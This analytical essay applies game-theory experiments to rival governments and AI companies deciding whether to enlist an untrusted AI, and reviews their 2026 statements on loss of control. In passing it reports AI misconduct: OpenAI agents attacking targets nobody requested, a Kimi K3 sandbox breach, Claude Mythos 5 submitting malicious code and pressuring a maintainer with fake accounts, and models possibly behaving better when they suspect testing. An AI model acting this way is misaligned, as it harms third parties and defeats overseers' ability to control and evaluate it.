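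Only five of the ten groups reached €120. If the game is treated as a single choice between giving €20 and giving nothing, giving was worthwhile for a player who saw at least an 11% chance that all five others would do their part. For that chance to be 11%, each of the five must be about 64% likely to do so, if they decide independently. Two factions have an advantage here, because each has only one other to worry about.

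Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, blames the failures mainly on the ban on communication. He argues that a treaty would have held without an outside enforcer. If one of the six countries withdrew, the other five would do best to cut their total contribution to €84. The country that left would then have to pay €36 or face the likely disaster. Either way, it could expect to end with €4, compared with €20 if it had stayed.

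### Known and unknown tipping points

Barrett's theory explains when fear of a disaster can take the place of enforcement. Ordinary cuts in emissions are a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays the whole cost of its cuts while the benefit is spread over the world. A tipping point at a known level of emissions changes this. If the other countries have cut just enough that one country's full share would avert the catastrophe, any shortfall in that share would cause it. The country will then do its share, as long as its own loss from the catastrophe would be large enough. This makes it a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which every country does enough and another in which none does.

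If nobody knows where the tipping point lies, a small shortfall makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. A country that does less than its share then keeps all the money it saves but bears only part of a small increase in expected damage, so the countries are usually back in a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect, as long as the average loss stays the same.

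Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both claims on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each, and up to ten more at €1 each, to give to the group. Every chip given paid 5 cents to every member. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would each give, but neither was binding.

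With the threshold at 150 chips, each player's share was 15, five of them expensive. A player who held back the five expensive chips saved €4.75, after subtracting the lost benefit, but brought on a loss of €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra expensive chip in that range lowered the risk by one percentage point. The chip cost the player who gave it €1 and was worth 20 cents to that player, 15 from the lower risk and the ordinary 5. It was worth €2 to the group.

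| What players knew | Average chips given by a group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| Threshold, but not the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Loss, but not the threshold (100 to 200) | 77 | none avoided it |
| Neither | 80 | none avoided it |

In both failures with a known threshold, one player gave much less than promised. Promises otherwise held well, with 98% of players giving at least what they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, players proposed a higher group total, about 166 chips on average, but about four in five then gave less than they had pledged. Players told the experimenters afterwards that they used high proposals to encourage others to give. The players in both games were students from the same university, and the difference in how well they kept their promises supports the earlier argument that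 a promise of restraint is worth much more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty is too much. Giving the last expensive chip is worthwhile if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which here is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges with the same average, using ten groups of ten players for each.

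| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the third row every group met with disaster, though the range was only ten chips wider. The results for the first and last rows are the same as in 2012, so they should not count as a second confirmation. The three ranges in between are the new evidence, and cooperation broke down about where the formula predicted.

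### Which case an untrusted AI resembles

Nobody knows whether an untrusted AI is treacherous, or how much access a treacherous one would need to take over. Doubt about its loyalty means a user can't be sure how much harm they would suffer by enlisting it, much like the uncertain loss that did not reduce cooperation in the laboratory. This doubt is more severe, though, because a loyal AI would do no damage, while the players' loss never fell below €10. Doubt about how much access a treacherous AI would need is like the uncertain threshold.

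If each staff decides only once whether to enlist the AI, the danger resembles a known threshold. One enlistment crosses it, and only the average severity of the result is uncertain. But armies rarely adopt a system all at once. A staff might let the AI plan supply routes in March, read intercepted messages in May and run the air defences in July. Any of these steps might give the AI enough access to cross the threshold, and nobody could say which. The staffs would then be much more like the players who did not know the threshold, particularly if both used copies of the same AI, so that the access each gave it counted towards a single total.

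Splitting the decision into small steps does not make enlisting the AI more worthwhile. Suppose full reliance on it carries a 20% danger, W is 1 and D is 9. If reliance is divided into ten equal steps, each step brings a gain of 0.1 and a danger of about 2%, or an expected loss of about 0.2. A staff that would refuse full reliance should therefore refuse every step, but one that treats 2% as nothing will accept all ten. If the first few steps bring most of the military benefit, accepting them may be sound, but the staffs then need to agree on where to stop. The laboratory pledges suggest that such an agreement would be easy to announce and hard to keep.

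The stakes give the staffs more reason for restraint than they gave the students. A player who held back all the expensive chips saved €9.50, while the disaster cost €15, less than twice as much. By the formula for the dividing line, a loss of €95 would have made full cooperation an equilibrium even with a range from 100 to 200. If a takeover is nine or ninety-nine times as bad as victory is good, even considerable uncertainty about the AI's tipping point need not bring back the prisoner's dilemma. The temptation threshold likewise compares what a side gains by its next step with the danger that step adds.

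Research into the AI's abilities could help by narrowing the range of uncertainty, but perhaps only in the last stage. In the laboratory, cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, while cutting it from 20 to 10 saved four out of ten for certain. Two staffs might therefore share test results for months, see no change in each other's behaviour, and conclude that sharing was pointless just before it would have begun to work.

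*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that groups cooperate more when the threshold for danger is uncertain than when there is no threshold. But the players in these climate games were not rivals. A player who gave nothing saved money but did not defeat anyone, and no player had to fear losing to the others.

### A race in which only the winner is in danger

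Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) focus on rivalry in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one other company. In every round, the two simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately.

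| Payoff in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies shared it. A company that won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

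Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. Nor did people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predict how often they chose Unsafe. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise found that a player's dislike of risk had no visible effect on contributions. The 10% treatment, added later, did produce somewhat more Unsafe play than the other two. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its test statistics and discussion support this one.)

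The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both findings come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail, so the findings need confirming. They are consistent with fear as a motive and with the desperate laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model.

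This doesn't show that danger fails to deter, because a player could take the danger seriously and still occasionally choose Unsafe. Even a 90% maximum risk left a strong temptation to go first. In a race of nine rounds, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 each, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from splitting the prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99.

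The danger also fell only on the winner of the race. The loser faced no setback of its own, however often it had chosen Unsafe, and the winner's setback did it no harm. A company that held back gave up the prize but was safe. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's argument, because the danger cancels out only if holding back gives no protection. Fernández Domingos and Han list the lack of a collective risk among their study's limitations.

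### Language models in the race

A general staff deciding whether to trust one AI might well ask another for advice, so it matters how language models play these games. In August 2026 the two researchers and a larger team published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), which compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same race.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
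|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The human average combines very different ways of playing. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 histories of play by people and models into eleven patterns, though some histories fit none of them. Humans produced all eleven patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two, both of which began with mutual Safe play. The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, the distance between the two companies for GPT-5-nano, and the assigned level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

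A model may choose cautiously without understanding the danger. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of the race. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the position after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its play also depended on labels. The story told around the game changed its choices when the letter P stood for Safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical. The researchers did not run this full test on the seven models in the table, most of which are probably much better at arithmetic.

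This race, too, endangers only the winner, so it offers no evidence about how models respond to a shared disaster. The scenarios that Cobben and colleagues wrote from the catalogue of AI risks are more relevant, because they include stag hunts and games of chicken set in armies, elections and hospitals. In each of 1,535 scenarios, a model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often models made the choice that was best for both sides together.

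| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt, as a faction would in theory if it cared only about its own payoff and trusted its rival. In chicken, such a faction would drive straight on, but the model usually swerved. GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model would advise. But they do show that which model gives the advice could matter as much as which game is being played.

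Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies on six models by telling them in the prompt that the two sides had exchanged messages, signed a contract or accepted a mediator. All the remedies raised the average share of good outcomes, and mediation raised it most, by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, messages raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight, as theory predicts. If two staffs are in chicken over an untrusted AI, a promise by one to leave it alone gives the other a reason to enlist it, and two such promises may end with both enlisting it.

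### A prize and a shared disaster together

None of these studies combined a prize for beating a rival with a disaster that ruins both. Players in the climate games faced a shared disaster but gained nothing by beating each other. The AI races offered a prize for winning, but only the winner risked disaster. In the stag hunts, the payoffs were fixed in advance, so nobody had to weigh a small chance of ruin against a likely gain.

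An experiment that combined them would be cheap to run. Two players could each start with €10 and choose whether to accept help from an unreliable machine. A player who accepted alone would win €1, and the other would lose €1. If both accepted, a coin toss would decide who won €1 and who lost €1. If either accepted, there would also be a fixed chance that the machine took €9 from each player instead. At a 5% chance, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is an assurance game in which each player needs to be at least 44% confident that the other will refuse the machine before refusing it too. If the loser lost €5 instead of €1, the required confidence would rise to 71%. If the loss stayed at €1 but each player had a separate machine with its own 20% chance of failing, the game would become harmony.

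The stag hunts suggest that most players would hold back in the 20% game if losing cost €1, and that groups would differ widely if it cost €5. These predictions assume that people respond to a one-in-five chance of losing €9 as they would to a certain loss of €1.80, the average loss. One reason to doubt this assumption is that the racing players behaved much the same whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

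## What rival governments and AI companies say they believe about the danger

Experimenters tell their players how likely a disaster is, but governments and companies have to judge that for themselves and guess what their rivals have concluded. For restraint to hold between them, each side has to believe that an AI could escape human control, that its own AI could do so and not only its rival's, and that the rival believes this too. In 2026, leaders in both China and the United States voiced worry that AI could escape human control. Few besides company leaders applied this worry to their own systems, and hardly anyone spoke about what the other side believed.

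Most of these statements are about how fast to build AI, not whether to accept help from a system already under suspicion. But AI companies now use each new model to help build the next, so the two choices can overlap. A company that does this before it knows whether the model is loyal is enlisting an untrusted AI against its competitors.

### Beijing's warnings and their audiences

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he stressed that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Another account of the speech, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), reports that he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines. He could say both without expecting AI to escape human control. Xi also urged all sides to oppose "overstretching" the concept of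 national security in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip exports. A country that is behind in AI benefits when the leading country slows down, whether or not its government believes AI could take over.

An essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence. It describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The journal is addressed to party officials, and a government determined to race would have little reason to alarm the people it needed to carry out that policy.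 But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Regulation is moving the same way. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites an official safety framework which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before the latest American warnings drew attention there. Standards are better evidence of concern than speeches, since somebody has to comply with them. But a government might want standards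 for ordinary reasons, and could still use AI against a rival after adopting them.

Chinese officials have said less about whether a Chinese AI could escape. The year's best-known break-outs involved American models, so an official reading *Qiushi* could take its warning to be about foreign AI. Thorbecke's column is meant to correct that impression, and it discusses a breach of a sandbox (a closed testing environment) involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thorbecke also cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. With so many developers, the leadership's caution doesn't guarantee that all of them will be careful.

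Some Chinese companies sound much less worried than the party's journal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If that is right, they recognize most of the benefits but little of the danger, so they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma regardless of what the party's theorists write.

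Xi also encouraged open-source AI in the Shanghai speech. Chinese developers defend open weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify such models, which is a fair point. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a government that thought its own country's AI might be treacherous would presumably want to be able to recall it.

### Winning and guardrails in Washington

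In September President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China in AI "and will continue to do so". Rendall and colleagues quote this and also cite a *New York Times* report headlined with his claim that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Someone who believes that sees little danger in American AI as long as the right person is in charge. They would put the probability of takeover close to zero, so their choice whether to enlist the AI would depend on the size of the prize.

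The administration's later acts are harder to interpret. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that Xi visited the White House that month and that AI was among the topics. The White House then took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China and encouraged further cooperation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applauds both in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline for AI incidents is useful mainly if an AI might do something its owners did not intend, so a government that agrees to one partly concedes that its own systems might do so.

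The hotline doesn't oblige anyone to hold back, but it could help each government learn what the other fears if both report their failures. Zhang and Du (2026) explain in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* that governments may not report them, because a report makes everyone safer but whoever makes it bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord's title doesn't show whether the signatories expect superintelligence. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. These precautions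 against American systems are real but modest, and a government worried only about hackers and bad publicity would want them too.

Trump met Xi again at a summit in Shenzhen in November. The next day he said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Beijing published only a brief account of the talks, and jacquesthibs found little further detail in it. The commitment Bessent described would limit how far either general staff could rely on an AI. But an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends is still involved, so both armies could keep the commitment and still enlist an untrusted AI.

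According to jacquesthibs, Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The remark is less confident than what he had said in September, though it is weak evidence.

American conduct doesn't fit the talk of winning very well either. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently treated AI as a race. Officials who were sure that the winner would take everything would hardly let their rival buy the chips. Either they value winning less than their slogans imply, or the chip industry persuaded them to allow the sales.

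### What company leaders say about their own systems

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is the clearest statement by any of the rivals that its own AI could get out of control. In what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

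More than 1,100 of the companies' employees had spoken first, in an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down and stopped short of asking for a slowdown, but their worries included the systems their own employers build.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. The leading American companies therefore come closest to holding the beliefs that an assurance game requires. Their leaders have publicly acknowledged a danger from AI, and each has heard the others do so.

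The probabilities that company leaders give are for the overall danger from AI, not the danger one company would add by going first. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. If going first carried those risks, they would deter anyone who thought an AI takeover would be more than three or four times as bad as victory would be good. But Amodei's figure covers many ways for AI to go wrong, and both men were describing a world in which many companies are building it. A company is deterred only by the danger it would add itself, which it may think is much smaller.

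In his November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He is probably right that care reduces the danger, but a company that trusts its own care has a reason to stay in front. If it thinks its own work adds a 1% chance of an AI takeover, a takeover would have to be ninety-nine times as bad as victory would be good to deter it from going first.

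The same essay says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official who read all this would learn that American companies fear both an AI takeover and China's success, and could reasonably doubt which fear would guide their decisions.

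Some Americans doubt the warnings too. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and a company in the lead has an interest in a slower race. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. If an adviser to the president reads the warnings as a business strategy, they can do little to convince Beijing that American companies are afraid.

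### Fourteen days of restraint

Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This is about as close as any company has come to temporarily declining help from an AI it doesn't yet trust.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much the company gives up, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect. Investors were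 not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company determined to win no matter what could also accept a sacrifice of this size, so the sacrifice is weak evidence of which kind of company is making it.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, from all the frontier companies. The difference is consistent with an assurance game, in which a company would hold back for long only if its rivals did, so it isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But it is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would also prefer a law that binds everyone to an unrestricted race. We could tell the two games apart only if the companies all agreed to wait 90 days and nobody could punish a company for cheating, since the agreement could then hold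 only in an assurance game.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices oblige its competitors to adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to lead this race to the top, which induces others to do the same. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead makes Anthropic's example more powerful but also accelerates the field. It is hard for a competitor to tell whether Anthropic stays ahead to set an example or just because it wants to be ahead.

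### What the break-outs changed

The effect of the break-outs is clearest in how Amodei's requests changed. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control, and thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later. News of the OpenAI attack broke in July. In September he asked for a slowdown and gave the incident as one of his two reasons. He wrote that it had done little damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was more capable and no better aligned might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

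His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This speed-up and the break-outs happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the break-outs alone would have influenced him. The staff letter came only days after the first reports, and its organisers may well have started work on it before those reports appeared.

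Still, the change is some evidence that a limited disaster would restrain rivals, which Tan doubts. The incident seems to have informed people's views of how likely AI is to go wrong, and some of those running the AI race drew similar conclusions from it. Thorbecke writes that the break-outs also intensified debate in China about near-term hazards and existential risks. A September article in *Global Times*, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, told Chinese readers that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. So people in China can learn what some Americans fear, although they may not learn that the American government shares the fear.

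The governments and companies have changed their conduct less than their statements. Anthropic has given outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have and adopted its short wait, the six companies have promised auditors, and the two governments have their hotline. These measures make trouble easier to notice, but none takes an AI away from anyone who wants to use it against a rival. Each company had reason to adopt some of them for its own protection, so the measures are weak evidence of willingness to bear a risk for the sake of mutual restraint.

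Later good behaviour by the models may also weaken the lesson. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect someone is watching. A company eager to use them has a motive to believe that they are safer.

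### Rational restraint, or a race nobody can slow

Analysts have interpreted the same year's events as quite different games. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so this claim is distinctive only if it means that each state would hold back if it were sure the other would. That would require both governments to believe the danger exceeds their temptation thresholds. Little that Trump has said suggests that he rates the danger that high.

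Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on AI development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such checks might be nearly enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the two states would also need penalties.

Zhang and Du think the superpowers are in a prisoner's dilemma and cannot slow down. They write that Washington fears slowing would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. But both are fears of slowing down alone, which states in an assurance game also have. Showing that this is a prisoner's dilemma would require evidence that either government would race even if it were certain the other had stopped. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the same label to military AI because each country accelerates to avoid falling victim to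 the other. This argument also relies on fear and gives no evidence that either country wants to exploit the other's restraint.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong had already argued in Fortune in January that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race. They cite the benefits of cooperating on policy and trade and of preventing mistakes, such as one side escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other. These are good reasons, but they would apply even if no AI could ever turn on its user, so they don't show that the fear of a takeover has changed the game.

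Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing the United States at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The danger is that China may feel compelled to race if Americans act as though it already is.

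This is a plausible account of how two rivals in an assurance game could end up in the wrong equilibrium. It is less certain that China is holding back because it fears AI. China has fewer chips, so it would look much the same if it were simply behind, and the ambitions of Zhipu and Tencent suggest that some Chinese companies would go faster if they could.

Equal restraint may not appeal to China if it is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model faces the same problem. So does Amodei's plan, which combines talks with China and firm export controls, because the controls press China to agree but also give it reason to expect that an agreement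 would keep it permanently behind.

Observers also disagree about whether trust has to come first. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treat distrust as the obstacle. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This is nearly the same as the condition for required trust, and confidence in a brake satisfies it as well as confidence in a government. But the brake has to cover the decision to enlist AI, and brakes on large training runs would not reveal whether an army had quietly put an existing AI in charge of its air defences.

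Lifland proposes a more demanding way to create confidence. He thinks the risks can become very small only after many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by America alone would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

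A pause would be a much more convincing signal than a 14-day wait, because a government that meant to win would give up a lot by pausing. Pausing is also less risky than holding out in a war, since the side that pauses can watch its rival and resume. How much time it would have depends on how quickly it noticed that China was going ahead and how large its lead was when it paused.
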